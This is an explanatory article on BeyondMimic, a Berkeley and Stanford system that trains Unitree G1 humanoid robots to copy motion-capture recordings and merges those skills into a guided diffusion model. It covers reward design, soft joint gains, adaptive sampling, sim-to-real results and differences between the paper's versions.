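# How BeyondMimic combines learned humanoid motion skills to perform unseen tasks

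## What BeyondMimic is and the ideas it uses

BeyondMimic is a control system for humanoid robots from a team at the University of California, Berkeley, and Stanford University. It trains a robot to copy recorded human movements, merges the resulting skills into one model, and then steers that model towards tasks that were absent from its training. For example, an operator can steer the robot with a joystick, even though its training consists only of copying recordings. When the operator pushes the stick forward, the robot walks forward in a gait that comes from the recordings, and when the operator moves the stick, the robot changes course. This requires no retraining. As Liao, Truong and colleagues explain in *BeyondMimic* (2025), the only addition is a short formula that measures how far the robot's predicted velocity is from the velocity commanded with the joystick.

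The robot is the G1, a small humanoid from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree. It is about 1.3 metres tall. In *Perceptive Humanoid Parkour*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) had one climb a 1.25-metre obstacle, 96% of its height. The version in Experiential Technologies' *G1 Moves* (2026), a dataset of motions for the robot, has 29 degrees of freedom, meaning 29 joint axes that its motors can turn independently. Robotics 24/7, in *Unitree Robotics teaches humanoids to dance with motion capture data*, put the base model's price at $16,000 and its running speed at about 2 metres per second. That price is low for a humanoid, which helps explain why so many laboratories test their methods on the G1.

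### How a humanoid learns to move

A two-legged robot falls over unless its posture is corrected many times a second. In BeyondMimic, as in most recent work on legged robots, a policy makes these corrections. A policy is a neural network that maps what the robot senses to motor commands. Its inputs include the angle and speed of each joint and an estimate of how the whole body is moving and turning. Its outputs are target joint positions, which the robot's electronics use to calculate how hard each motor should push.

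Engineers train such a network with reinforcement learning. The policy tries actions, a formula called the reward scores the outcome, and the training procedure adjusts the network so that high-scoring actions become more likely. A robot controlled by an untrained policy falls almost at once, and the policy needs an enormous number of attempts to improve. Training therefore takes place in a physics simulator, where falls do no damage and thousands of copies of the robot can run in parallel. Experiential Technologies used 8,192 parallel simulated environments to train its G1 policies.

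The finished policy then has to work on a physical machine that it has never controlled. This step, which roboticists call sim-to-real transfer, is hard because simulations simplify the robot and its surroundings. A simulated character can be given its exact position and motors of unlimited strength, but a real G1 has to estimate its position and speed from imperfect sensors, its motors have limits, and its joints and feet behave in ways the simulator leaves out. Researchers commonly vary the simulation at random during training, changing the friction of the floor or shifting the robot's centre of mass, so that the policy cannot depend on one exact set of physical conditions. However, Liao and colleagues count excessive randomisation among the faults of earlier work, along with jitter and poor motion quality.

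### From one task to one clip to many motions

Most of the labour goes into designing the reward. To train a robot to walk, an engineer writes a reward that gives credit for moving at the right speed and penalises whatever looked wrong in the first attempts. The resulting policy can walk, sometimes very reliably, but it cannot do anything else. Jumping needs another reward and another round of training. The movement also tends to look mechanical, because it is difficult to write a formula for what makes a gait look human.

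DeepMimic, which Xue Bin Peng and colleagues published in 2018, replaced most of that formula with a recording of a human performer. The policy earns reward for matching the performer's pose at each moment, so the same reward works for a cartwheel or a kick, and the natural movement comes from the data. Gizmodo reported at the time that the Berkeley researchers' simulated humanoids had learned more than 25 motions, including somersaults and breakdancing. BeyondMimic's tracking method builds directly on this idea.

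The recordings come from motion capture, which measures how a performer's body moves. A G1 is shorter than an adult, has different proportions, and bends in different places, so engineers convert each recording to fit the robot's body, a step they call retargeting. In the Experiential Technologies pipeline, software calculates the joint angles that bring the robot as close as possible to the performer's pose, a simulator works out where every part of the robot would then be, and reinforcement learning starts from there. The OmniRetarget project, discussed in IEEE RAS's interview *Lujie Yang on Teaching Humanoid Robots by Preserving Interactions*, aims to keep the relationships between the body, the objects it handles and the ground, even where the pose has to change. For example, if a person lifts a box with both hands, a robot with shorter arms needs to have both hands on the box too.

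A recording converted in this way is a reference motion, and a policy trained to reproduce it is a tracking policy. Such a policy is limited to the motion it was trained on, such as a side kick. Several groups got real humanoids to perform impressive single motions, but each motion required separate work. According to Liao and colleagues, the ASAP system used trials on the physical robot to learn a correction that made its simulator more faithful, but each motion needed its own correction, which tended to fit only that motion. KungfuBot and HuB relied on randomisation that their developers had tuned by hand, again for one short motion at a time.

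Adversarial motion priors, which Peng and colleagues introduced in 2021, let a policy learn from a library of motion recordings without copying any one of them from start to finish. A second network learns to distinguish the policy's movements from the recorded ones, and the policy earns reward when that network misclassifies its movements as recorded. The policy can then pursue a goal, such as reaching a target, while moving in the general style of the recordings. But the goal is still specified through a reward, so a new goal requires new training.

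Other researchers kept the tracking approach and trained each policy on many recordings. This worked well for animated characters before it worked for robots. Liao and colleagues judged that early robot versions, including OmniH2O and HumanPlus, moved much worse than their animated counterparts. Later systems did better, but TWIST tracked mostly static motions, and GMT handled some dynamic ones by no longer making the robot follow the reference's path across the floor. The approach was still convenient. Popular Science, in *Humanoid robot learns to Waltz with the grace of … a robot*, described a robot that repeated a researcher's movements about a second later, with no new training for each movement.

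That was the state of tracking in August 2025, and it has improved quickly since. *OmniXtreme* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, July 2026) presented one policy that performs multiple extreme motions on real robots. *SuperMimic* compared trackers on 129,514 motions, and after three hours of training on one graphics processor, its own tracker overtook SONIC, which had needed seven days on 128 of them. Humanoids that can copy many movements are no longer unusual, so BeyondMimic now stands out more for what it does with the movements after learning them.

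### Why copying is not enough

A tracking policy needs a reference motion for every moment it runs, but no recording exists of a robot walking around a chair that somebody has just put down. An obvious solution is to have a planner generate a suitable motion and a tracking policy, acting as the controller, carry it out.

Many recent planners are diffusion models, which are best known for generating images. To train one, engineers take real examples, add random noise in varying amounts, and teach a network to recover the originals. To produce something new, they start from pure noise and apply the network repeatedly, removing a little noise each time, until a plausible example is left. A diffusion model trained on movements instead of images generates movements.

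Diffusion models suit humanoid motion because there is often more than one right way to move. A robot facing a pillar can pass it on the left or on the right, and a network that had learned the average of the two would steer the robot into the pillar. A diffusion model produces one or the other, depending on the noise it starts from. It also generates its output in many small steps, and BeyondMimic gives the model a task by nudging each step towards a goal.

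A planner of this sort usually generates positions over time without accounting for forces or balance. It can produce a turn too sharp for the robot's motors or a step that leaves the body unsupported. The controller has trained on motions that a body really performed, so the robot may fall when the plan is physically impossible. Liao and colleagues call this the "planning-control gap". Timing makes the problem worse. A planner that runs rarely leaves the robot following an outdated plan after the chair has moved, but if it runs constantly, each new plan can contradict the last and the robot may never settle on a side.

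*From Language to Locomotion* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same criticism of robots that take spoken or written instructions. Usually, one model turns text into human motion, another step retargets that motion to the robot, and a controller tracks the result. The paper objects that errors accumulate across these steps and that each step adds delay. Both groups were proposing an alternative to the divided design, so they had a reason to emphasize its faults, and neither shows that it must fail. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that frequent replanning had shown promise in simulation, but say that nobody had yet made it work on a real robot.

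Removing the planner means there is no plan for the controller to execute badly, but it also makes the robot harder to direct toward new tasks. A diffusion model can generate motor commands directly, an approach known as Diffusion Policy, which researchers have used to run four-legged robots through a range of gaits. A task such as "stand next to the door" specifies where the body should be, and joint commands don't show where the body will end up. Because there is no simple way to compare the two, a new task generally requires retraining.

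BeyondMimic gets round this by using one diffusion model to generate both the states the robot is about to pass through and the actions that take it there. Guiding the predicted states toward a goal therefore changes the actions too. An earlier system called Diffuser pioneered this approach, though with limited robustness. Its successor, Decision Diffuser, calculated actions from the predicted states instead, because generated actions had proved too fragile to use. Diffuse-CLoC, which several members of the BeyondMimic team published earlier in 2025, made generating both together work well for animated characters. NVIDIA's MaskedMimic had meanwhile reached a similar flexibility by training a controller to fill in a whole motion from a partial description. NVIDIA named real robots as a natural extension in its article on unified whole-body control for physically simulated humanoids. BeyondMimic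 brought guided state-and-action diffusion to a physical humanoid and contributed tracking policies good enough to supply its training data.

### Two versions of the paper

The BeyondMimic paper has two quite different versions. The team posted the first preprint on 11 August 2025 and updated it on each of the next two days. It has six authors: Qiayuan Liao, Takara Truong and Xiaoyu Huang, who contributed equally and settled their order by coin toss, then Guy Tevet, Koushil Sreenath and C. Karen Liu. Liao announced the preprint and a code release together. On 13 November 2025 the team replaced the text with a rewritten version, the revised paper, and added a seventh author, Yuman Gao, whom they had thanked in the first preprint for help with the experiments.

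*BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong and colleagues, 2026) then appeared in the journal *Science Robotics* (DOI 10.1126/scirobotics.adx8924). The research index Frontier dates the journal version to 26 August 2026, which is the date to use. Second-hand coverage ordinarily follows a journal article by two or three weeks, which can make this look like a September paper. For instance, 商傳媒's *跨校研究推 AI 框架 人形機器人學會高擬真人類動作* (2026) is a Taiwanese news item of 13 September that relays a report from the technology site Hackster.io.

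The differences between the texts are large enough that a figure for BeyondMimic means little without knowing which one it comes from.

| | First preprint (August 2025) | Revised paper (November 2025, then *Science Robotics*) |
|---|---|---|
| Most demanding motions named in the abstract | Jumping spins, sprinting, cartwheels | Aerial cartwheels, spin-kicks, flip-kicks, sprinting |
| Clips run on the physical robot | 29 from long recordings, plus 4 short ones | 30 |
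| Skills in the merged model | Varied walking | Walking, running and cartwheels among others |
| How the merged model represents motor commands | Directly | As compressed codes, or latents, which a decoder turns back into commands |
| Tasks absent from training | Joystick control, waypoints, obstacle avoidance | The same, plus motion inpainting (completing a motion from a few specified poses or moments) |
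| Human judges of motion quality | None | 77 |

The third row matters most because it bears on general-purpose control. In the first preprint, the cartwheels and spins came from the tracking policies, each of which could only replay its own recording. The model that took new tasks had learned from walking motions alone, so it was in effect a steerable walking controller. Liao and colleagues explained the reason for caution, a key limitation in moving between distinct skills. The model often stayed stuck in its current skill when the desired one was too different. Three months later, their abstract made a much bigger claim, listing "seamless task switching" and the composition of agile behaviours among the system's abilities.

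In both versions, the waypoint and obstacle demonstrations also use motion capture during the tests, which is easy to miss in the videos. An external capture system supplies the positions of the robot and the objects around it, so the G1 does not have to find obstacles with its own sensors.

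## Training policies to copy human motion

BeyondMimic's first stage trains the tracking policies whose movements the merged model later learns. Liao and colleagues wanted to train all of these policies with the same reward, inputs and settings, whether the recording showed a shuffling walk or a cartwheel, and even if it ran for minutes. They described the method in the first preprint, and other groups have since reimplemented it and tested some of its design choices one at a time.

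### The recordings

Most of the recordings come from LAFAN1, a motion-capture dataset that Harvey and colleagues published in 2020 and Unitree retargeted to the G1. The 40 recordings last several minutes each and fall into broad categories such as walking, dancing, running, jumping, fighting, and falling over and getting up. Each recording contains many movements. One of the dances includes a cartwheel, for example, so a policy for that dance has to learn the cartwheel along with the rest of the dance.

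Liao and colleagues picked 25 of the recordings at random, making sure every category had at least one. They added four short clips that earlier systems had learned with special tuning: Cristiano Ronaldo's goal celebration from ASAP, a side kick from KungfuBot, and two one-legged balances from HuB.

Each policy learns one recording. Wang and colleagues write that a single policy for the whole library tracks the motions less faithfully as the library grows more diverse, especially fast motions on real robots. *ZEST* (Sleiman, Li and colleagues, 2026), a motion-copying system from the RAI Institute and Boston Dynamics, also used a specialised policy for every skill run on a robot, because a shared policy would need longer training to practise each skill as often. This approach requires a separate training run for every recording, which is acceptable in BeyondMimic because the next stage merges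 the policies anyway.

A retargeted file lists only the robot's position, orientation and joint angles, 30 times a second. A script in HybridRobotics' public release, *BeyondMimic Motion Tracking Code*, uses these to calculate where each part of the body is, which way it points and how fast it is moving. This calculation, called forward kinematics, works outwards from the pelvis. The pelvis and hip angles determine the position of the thighs, the thighs and knee angles determine the position of the shins, and so on to the feet. HybridRobotics says users should then be able to train on any LAFAN1 motion without tuning parameters. The BeyondMimic project page shows 24 clips from policies trained with identical settings on 14 of the long recordings.

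### A target that moves with the robot

The simplest objective, to put every part of the body exactly where the recording has it, goes wrong as soon as the robot drifts. If a push leaves the robot half a metre to one side of the recorded path, every hand and foot target is half a metre out of place relative to its body, and it has to distort its stride to reach them. At the other extreme, the objective can drop the requirement to follow the recorded path, as in GMT. The robot then keeps the style of the recorded motion but can wander.

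Liao and colleagues chose something in between. They pick one part of the robot, usually the pelvis or torso, as the anchor. The anchor's own target is its recorded pose, so the policy can still see how far it has strayed from the path. The targets for the other parts move with the robot. The method takes each part's recorded position relative to the recorded anchor, turns it to match the robot's heading, and places it around the spot where the robot actually is. In symbols, the target position of part b is

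p̂_b = p_Δ + R_Δ · (p_b − p_anchor)

where p_b and p_anchor are the recorded positions, R_Δ is a rotation about the vertical axis by the difference in heading, and p_Δ combines the robot's actual horizontal position with the recorded height.

For example, suppose that at one moment in a recording, the pelvis is at x = 2.0 metres and y = 0, facing along the x axis, with one foot on the floor 0.3 metres ahead of it. The robot's pelvis is instead at x = 1.8 and y = 0.1, and the robot has turned 90 degrees to the left, so it faces along the y axis. The recorded foot position, x = 2.3 and y = 0, would be half a metre to the robot's right and slightly behind it. The shifted target is x = 1.8 and y = 0.4, which is 0.3 metres in front of the robot, as in the recording.

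The height stays as recorded because a robot whose pelvis is 20 centimetres too low is probably falling, while one that is 20 centimetres off to the side can still dance correctly. If the targets sank with the pelvis, the collapse would score as good tracking. For the same reason, the method corrects for heading but not tilt, so a robot that leans too far forward gets no allowance for it.

The target velocities also stay as recorded, including their direction. A robot that has turned off course therefore still loses some reward for travelling the wrong way, even though its hand and foot targets have turned with it. Engineers who care about the path can add a reward for keeping the anchor close to its recorded pose. The objective leaves out some body parts, because many of a humanoid's parts are close together and tracking all of them adds computation for little benefit.

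### What the policy observes

At each step, the policy receives a list of numbers describing the present moment and its own last command, with no other record of the past. On a G1 with 29 joints, the list has 160 entries.

| Input | Entries | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded joint angles and speeds | 58 | Identify the current moment in the recording |
| Anchor's position and orientation error | 9 | Help the robot balance and return to the path |
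| Robot's own velocity and rate of turning | 6 | Describe how the whole body is moving |
| Actual joint angles and speeds | 58 | Describe the robot's posture |
| Previous command | 29 | Help the policy act smoothly |

Liao and colleagues include the recorded joint angles in the policy's inputs only to indicate how far the motion has progressed. The reward does not depend on matching them. The recorded joint speeds help because poses alone can be ambiguous. Halfway through a squat, for example, a body going down looks much like a body coming up. In *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?*, Amadio and Hoffman (2026) tested this on their own G1 tracker. When they removed the recorded joint speeds from its inputs, tracking errors rose by 7% to 15%, even though the policy also had access to its last ten steps.

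The anchor error has nine entries, three for position and six for orientation. The six orientation entries are the first two columns of a rotation matrix, and they change smoothly as the body turns. The third column is redundant because it can be computed from the other two. Three angles could also give the orientation, but angles jump, for instance from 359 degrees to 0, and neural networks handle sudden jumps badly.

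When the G1's estimates of its position and its speed over the ground are unreliable, or when drifting off the path doesn't matter, engineers can drop the six entries that depend on those estimates and train the policy on the remaining 154.

Researchers disagree about whether a tracker should also receive recent history as input. In Amadio and Hoffman's tests, removing the ten-step history raised errors in the position and orientation of the robot's base by 38% to 50%. But when Sleiman and colleagues included 20 steps (0.4 seconds) of history, training slowed down or failed to converge in the time allowed. They warned that this might be specific to their network and settings. Amadio and Hoffman's network has a separate component for compressing the history, which may explain some of the difference. Neither policy receives an estimate of the robot's speed over the ground, and recent history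 is one way to infer it. BeyondMimic normally supplies that estimate directly, so it has less to gain from history.

Training also uses a second network, the critic, which predicts how much more reward the policy will earn. The learning procedure reinforces actions that turn out better than the critic predicted. The critic never runs on the robot, so it can use information available only in simulation. Liao and colleagues give it the exact pose of every body part relative to the anchor. When Sleiman and colleagues removed such privileged information from their own critic, its predictions became noisier and the resulting policies were less robust.

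### The reward

DeepMimic's developers reported in Robohub's *Towards a virtual stuntman* that minimising the difference between a character's pose and the recorded pose worked surprisingly well. BeyondMimic also minimises this difference, but measures it in space for each body part. Small joint errors can have large effects at the end of a limb. If a hip is five degrees off, a foot at the end of a straight 60-centimetre leg lands about five centimetres from where it should be, which is enough to affect the balance of a robot standing on that foot.

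The reward considers four kinds of error: position, orientation, velocity and angular velocity, which is the speed at which a part turns. For each kind, the procedure squares the error of every tracked part, takes the average, e, and converts it into a score:

score = exp(−e / σ²)

The constant σ sets how quickly the score falls as the error grows. Amadio and Hoffman use a score of the same form and set σ to 0.3 metres for the position of body parts. With that value, a robot whose parts are all 10 centimetres out of place scores 0.89. The score falls to 0.37 at 30 centimetres and 0.02 at 60 centimetres. Liao and colleagues give their four scores equal weight. Each is 1 for a perfect match, so together they can reach 4 at each step.

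Because the scores are always positive, the policy earns more reward for every extra second the robot stays upright. If the formula only subtracted the squared error, the policy could do best by falling over at once, since that would end the episode and stop the losses. Squared errors also have no upper limit, so one very large error could outweigh many good moments. The drawback of the positive scores is that they barely change when the robot is far from its target, so a policy that has completely lost the motion gets little indication of how to recover it. Training therefore ends such episodes early.

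Three penalties reduce the total. The first applies when a joint gets too close to the end of its range. The second applies when a command differs sharply from the previous one, which shows up as jitter on hardware. The third counts the body parts, other than the hands and feet, that are pressing too hard against another part of the robot.

Many systems use more reward terms than BeyondMimic. Amadio and Hoffman also penalise sliding feet and heavy footfalls, and GMT has a term that encourages a regular gait. Such terms help with ordinary walking but can conflict with other recorded motions. The moonwalk, which Liao and colleagues had the G1 perform, consists largely of sliding the feet, so penalising sliding would push the policy away from the motion it is supposed to copy. Liao and colleagues kept only the penalties they considered critical for transfer to a real robot.

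### Soft joints

A simple control loop at each joint turns the policy's target angle into torque, the turning force of the motor:

torque = k_p × (target angle − actual angle) − k_d × joint speed

The joint behaves as if a spring of stiffness k_p were pulling it towards the target while a damper of strength k_d slowed it down.

Animators usually choose very stiff springs, which quickly pull each joint almost exactly to its target. Controlling a limb in mid-air then requires little more than specifying where it should go. This works in a simulation with perfect measurements and no torque limit.

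High stiffness amplifies the effect of sensor errors on a robot. If a sensor misreads a joint angle by 0.01 radians, about half a degree, a motor with a stiffness of 40 newton-metres per radian applies an unwanted torque of 0.4 newton-metres, which hardly matters. At a stiffness of 1,000, the unwanted torque is 10 newton-metres, and the joint shakes because the error changes from moment to moment. A stiff leg also cannot give way when the foot hits the ground, so the gears and the rest of the body take the impact.

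High stiffness also makes it harder for the policy to tell how much torque a joint is producing. The policy can estimate this roughly from the gap between its last commanded angle and the current angle. At a stiffness of 40 newton-metres per radian, a torque of 10 newton-metres requires a gap of 0.25 radians. At a stiffness of 1,000, the gap would be 0.01 radians, no bigger than the sensor error.

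Liao and colleagues calculate the stiffness and damping of each joint with a rule from a 2025 workshop presentation by Marc Raibert and Farbod Farshidian:

k_p = I · ω²

k_d = 2 · I · ζ · ω

Here I is the motor's effective inertia at the joint. Because the gearbox makes the motor spin faster than the joint, I equals the rotor's own inertia multiplied by the square of the gear ratio. With a gear ratio of 20, a rotor inertia of 0.000025 kg·m² is multiplied by 400, giving 0.01 kg·m². The natural frequency ω is how fast the motor would swing back and forth on the spring without damping. The damping ratio ζ describes how quickly the swinging dies away. At ζ = 1 the joint settles as fast as it can without overshooting, below 1 it overshoots, and above 1 it approaches the target more slowly.

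The team set ζ to 2 and ω to 10 hertz, which they describe as relatively low. In radians per second, ω is 2π × 10, or about 62.8. For the joint with an inertia of 0.01, the stiffness is then 0.01 × 62.8², or about 39.5 newton-metres per radian, and the damping is 2 × 0.01 × 2 × 62.8, or about 2.5 newton-metre-seconds per radian. Amadio and Hoffman got very similar values when they applied the rule to the G1, with a stiffness of 40.18 and a damping of 2.56 for the joints that swing the leg forward and twist it at the hip.

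Liao and colleagues chose a damping ratio of 2, which would make the motor alone sluggish, because the rule ignores the inertia of the limb that the joint also has to move. Sleiman and colleagues use the same rule with a ratio of 1. If the limb makes the true inertia four times larger, the same spring and damper give half the natural frequency, 5 hertz, and half the damping ratio. A ratio of 2 then falls to 1, and the joint settles without overshooting. A ratio of 1 would fall to 0.5, and the joint would overshoot.

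A scale converts each policy output into an angle. The scale is a quarter of the joint's maximum torque divided by its stiffness, which is 0.548 radians, or about 31 degrees, for the G1's forward hip joint. An output of 1 therefore produces a quarter of the maximum torque in any joint at rest in its default position. Liao and colleagues let the target angles go beyond the joint's physical range. This is sometimes necessary with a soft spring, because a joint near the end of its range can push hard in that direction only if its target lies beyond the range.

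Amadio and Hoffman compared this rule with the stiffer, hand-picked settings common in other trackers, which raise stiffness from about 40 to 100 in that hip joint and from about 40 to 150 in the waist's twisting joint. In simulation, the stiffer policy's peak torque was 13% higher across the whole body and 41% higher in the upper body. On a real G1 crouching with the stiffer settings, peak torque rose from 54.5 to 75.2 newton-metres and the ankles visibly oscillated, though average torque hardly changed.

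However, the stiffer policy still completed its motions on the robot, and in simulation it tracked the limbs slightly better. The experiment supports the claim that soft joints are easier on the hardware, but it doesn't show that moderately stiff joints fail. The real-robot comparison also used only one crouching motion.

It is less settled which joint angles the policy's output should be added to. BeyondMimic adds it to a fixed default posture, while Sleiman and colleagues add it to the recorded joint angles, so the policy only has to learn corrections. In their tests, the fixed posture gave the worst results of any variant. An untrained policy produces outputs near zero, so with a fixed posture, a robot that begins in the middle of a cartwheel is pulled hard towards a standing pose. Amadio and Hoffman found a much smaller effect: a fixed posture raised limb-tracking errors by 5% or 6% and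 made no consistent difference to the robot's base. BeyondMimic learned its cartwheels with a fixed posture, so that approach can work, but starting from the recorded angles looks safer for a new system.

### Practising the hard parts

A training episode can start at any moment in the recording. The simulator puts the robot in the recorded pose at the recorded speed, with small random changes, and the policy takes over. DeepMimic introduced this method. Without it, a policy that always fell after ten seconds would never practise the rest of the motion. An episode counts as a failure if the anchor's height or tilt differs too much from the recording, or if a hand or foot is too far from its recorded height.

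Earlier systems chose each episode's starting moment uniformly at random. In a three-minute recording, a two-second cartwheel then gets about one start in 90, while the policy mostly practices steps it already knows. Liao and colleagues instead used adaptive sampling, which starts more episodes where the policy tends to fail. *Learning a Single Policy for Diverse Behaviors on a Quadrupedal Robot* had already described an adaptive method that focused a four-legged robot's training on challenging skills without causing it to forget the others.

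BeyondMimic's version divides the recording into bins of one second and keeps a failure rate for each. A moving average smooths the rates, so that a few unlucky falls don't suddenly redirect the training. The procedure then passes some of the blame backwards in time, since a fall usually results from a mistake made shortly before it. Each bin's score is its own failure rate plus a shrinking fraction of the rates in the bins that follow:

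score of bin s = r_s + γ · r_(s+1) + γ² · r_(s+2) + …

where r is the smoothed failure rate and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Dividing each score by the total gives that bin's share of the starts. Finally, the procedure mixes in a uniform share, so that every bin keeps getting some practice and the policy doesn't forget the easy parts.

For example, the robot might walk, run up and do a cartwheel in a three-second recording. In this example, γ is 0.5, blame reaches back one bin, and the uniform share is 10%.

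| | Walk | Run-up | Cartwheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed failure rate | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Score after spreading blame | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Share of starts | 5.6% | 38.9% | 55.6% |
| Share after adding the uniform part | 8.3% | 38.3% | 53.3% |

If failure rates alone determined where episodes start, 17% would start in the run-up and none in the walk. Attributing part of each failure to the motion before it more than doubles the run-up's share, which is useful if the cartwheel fails because the robot enters it too slowly. As the policy learns the cartwheel, its failure rate there drops and more episodes automatically start in other parts of the motion.

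To test how much this matters, Liao and colleagues trained policies for five motions with and without it. They counted the training iterations (rounds of collecting experience and updating the network) until the policy could complete the whole motion in MuJoCo, a different physics simulator from the one used for training.

| Motion | Uniform sampling | Adaptive sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Ronaldo celebration (short) | 3,000 | 1,500 |
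| Swallow balance (short) | 2,800 | 1,800 |
| First dance recording (long) | Failed at the cartwheel | 8,000 |
| Second dance recording (long) | Failed at the spinning jump | 9,000 |
| Fight and sports recording (long) | Failed at a balance | 10,000 |

Without adaptive sampling, training on the long recordings had still failed after 30,000 iterations, at least three times as many as the adaptive runs needed. Adaptive sampling saves time on short clips and seems to be necessary for training to work on long ones. This difference is expected, because a short clip has few easy seconds to waste practice on. The table gives one result per motion and doesn't show how much repeated runs would vary, so the exact savings on the short clips are less reliable than the consistent failures on the long ones. It also shows only whether the robot reaches the end of the motion, not how well it moves.

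Sleiman and colleagues got a similar result on a larger scale. They trained one policy in simulation on 15 motions for Boston Dynamics' Atlas humanoid and tested each motion 10,000 times under varied conditions. Without adaptive sampling, the policy performed worse because it got too little practice at the difficult segments. During training, they also supported the robot with a simulated force on its body, which faded as the robot improved. Without this force, training took about 20 hours to reach the performance that the full method reached in ten. BeyondMimic doesn't use such a force, and its results suggest that a policy can learn cartwheels without one, though possibly more slowly.

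Amadio and Hoffman's training runs took about 25 hours for 20,000 iterations, with 8,192 simulated robots on a single high-end graphics card. More recent trackers train much faster, and *Trust What Repeats* (2026) cites two whose developers advertise training in minutes on one card.

### Keeping randomisation small

Liao and colleagues randomise only three physical properties of the simulation: the friction of the ground, the position of the torso's centre of mass, and the zero point of each joint. The centre of mass shifts if a battery or cable is not exactly where the model has it. If a joint's sensor is slightly out of calibration, every reading and command for that joint is off by the same small angle, and the simulator imitates this by shifting both. They also disturb the simulated robot during training so that the policy learns to recover.

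Amadio and Hoffman's similar setup, for example, varies the friction coefficient between 0.3 and 1.2 and moves the torso's centre of mass by up to five centimetres. It also pushes the robot every one to three seconds, changing its horizontal velocity by up to half a metre per second in each direction.

Many engineers would vary more of the training conditions. NVIDIA's *Domain Randomization & Sim2Sim*, a guide for users of its training software, also recommends adding noise to the motor commands and sensor readings, and offers a configuration based on BeyondMimic as a starting point. A wider range of conditions may not make a policy safer, though, because the policy has to find one way of moving that works across the whole range. If the floor might be icy, the best policy takes short, careful steps even when the floor is rubber. A robot that enters a cartwheel that cautiously will be too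 slow to get all the way round. Sleiman and colleagues likewise warn that too much variation can make policies overly conservative or overly aggressive.

Using less randomisation means relying more on an accurate model of the robot. Liao and colleagues think their success in moving from simulation to hardware probably comes from careful modelling combined with targeted randomisation, the choice of inputs and commands, and fast software on the robot. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. Their ablations cover adaptive sampling and the merged model's description of the robot's state, so the preprint does not show how much worse the policies would have been with twice the randomisation.

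The best outside support for randomising little comes from *ZEST*, which used a similarly moderate amount of randomisation and added small changes in the weight of the robot's parts. Its policies worked on the G1, the 100-kilogram Atlas and the four-legged Spot without further training. *ZEST* also involved a great deal of work on modelling the motors, so the advice may be harder to follow for a laboratory with a less well-documented robot.

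### The recipe after the first preprint

In the abstract of the revised paper, Liao and colleagues call their tracking method "compact" and report that they again trained every motion with the same settings. The motions are harder than before. In the aerial cartwheel, for example, the robot's hands never touch the floor, so for part of the motion it is in the air and can't push against anything to correct a bad takeoff.

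The rule for soft joints appears to have stayed the same since the first preprint. Amadio and Hoffman cite the version with seven authors, but the formulas they attribute to BeyondMimic match the first preprint's. They also use the same frequency of 10 hertz and damping ratio of 2.

Liao also helped build a second implementation in *mjlab*, a free toolkit for training robots in simulation. Zakka, Liao and colleagues (2026) describe its motion-copying task as DeepMimic with BeyondMimic's extensions. The policy still observes an anchor pose, and the reward still compares the positions of body parts relative to the robot and penalises self-collision. One difference is that the reward includes a standard term for the robot's position and orientation in the room, which was optional in the first preprint. This term directly rewards the policy for returning to the recorded path after a push.

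## How well the robot copies human motion

The merged model learns from what the tracking policies do in simulation, so a policy's stumble can end up in its training data. At a minimum, each policy needs to get through its whole recording without falling. Liao and colleagues tested this in MuJoCo, a simulator the policies had not trained in. All 25 policies for the long LAFAN1 recordings and the policies for the four short clips reached the end.

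Each simulator simplifies the contact between foot and floor differently, and a policy can succeed in simulation by relying on those simplifications, for example by pushing off at an angle that would make a real foot slip. A policy that also works in a second simulator is less likely to have this fault, although both simulators may simplify the robot's motors in similar ways.

The long recordings last about three minutes each, so the test covered roughly 75 minutes of motion. The policies also had to handle transitions between movements, but only where the performer had made them. The merged model has to switch between skills at moments no performer chose, and success at tracking is weak evidence that it can do so.

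Completion is also a coarse measure, because a robot that finishes a dance with its arms well behind the beat counts the same as one that matches the dancer closely. The first preprint gives no average tracking error for either the simulated or the physical robot, so the team's claim of "state-of-the-art motion quality" rests mostly on videos.

### On the physical robot

The team's test area was too small for many of the full recordings, so they picked 29 shorter clips for the G1, favouring movements that were fast or involved a lot of ground contact. They say all 29 come from the long recordings, but they seem to list 29 only if the four short clips are included. The excerpts range from about five seconds of walking to one complete dance, and last roughly a quarter of an hour in total.

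| Type of motion | Examples performed by the G1 |
|---|---|
| Short and dynamic | Ronaldo's goal celebration, side kick |
| Balance | Standing on one leg, swallow balance (leaning forward on one leg with the other stretched out behind) |
| Very dynamic | Hops on one leg and on two, two cartwheels in a row, sprints out and back, forward jumps with 180-degree and 360-degree spins |
| Stylised | Charleston, moonwalk, walking like an elderly person, dropping from a walk into a crawl, badminton and tennis strokes |

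Liao and colleagues believed that no earlier published research, except possibly work on Boston Dynamics' Atlas, had shown a humanoid performing these very dynamic motions. The motions were parts of three-minute recordings, so the policy that performed the spinning jump had also learned the rest of its recording.

The G1 did all this tracking with its own computer and sensors, without the external motion capture used in the waypoint and obstacle demonstrations. One run of the policy takes less than a millisecond on the robot's processor. The software updates its estimate of the robot's position and velocity every two milliseconds, so the policy can finish before the next estimate arrives.

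The state estimator relies on an assumption about which parts of the robot touch the ground, and this assumption fails in motions such as getting up from the floor. For these motions, the team either corrected the robot's position with a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances to the surroundings) or removed the policy inputs that depend on the estimate. The training settings were the same for every motion, but the changes to sensing and inputs slightly qualify the claim of one recipe for every motion.

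The choice of clips makes the results harder to interpret. The clips were difficult, which counts in the system's favour, but about half of the long recordings contributed none, including all three devoted entirely to fighting. Liao and colleagues do not say whether they tried other excerpts on the robot and failed. The results therefore show that the method can produce these motions on a real robot, but not how likely it is to work for a randomly chosen motion.

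BeyondMimic also gives no repeat counts for most motions. The exceptions are short dynamic motions, such as the celebration and the side kick, which the robot performed five times in a row without visibly losing stability. Five successes are encouraging, but a policy that succeeds only 80% of the time would still manage five in a row about a third of the time. BeyondMimic describes the cartwheels and spins as reliable without giving the number of attempts.

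### Against systems tuned for one motion

The four short clips allow a comparison with ASAP, KungfuBot and HuB. BeyondMimic learned all four with its usual settings.

| Earlier system | Shared motion | Special work in the earlier system | Result with BeyondMimic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP | Ronaldo's celebration | A correction to the simulator, learned from trials on the physical robot | Five in a row |
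| KungfuBot | Side kick | Hand-tuned randomisation | Five in a row |
| HuB | Single-leg balance and swallow balance | Randomisation and settings tuned for each motion | Completed, with occasional recovery movements |

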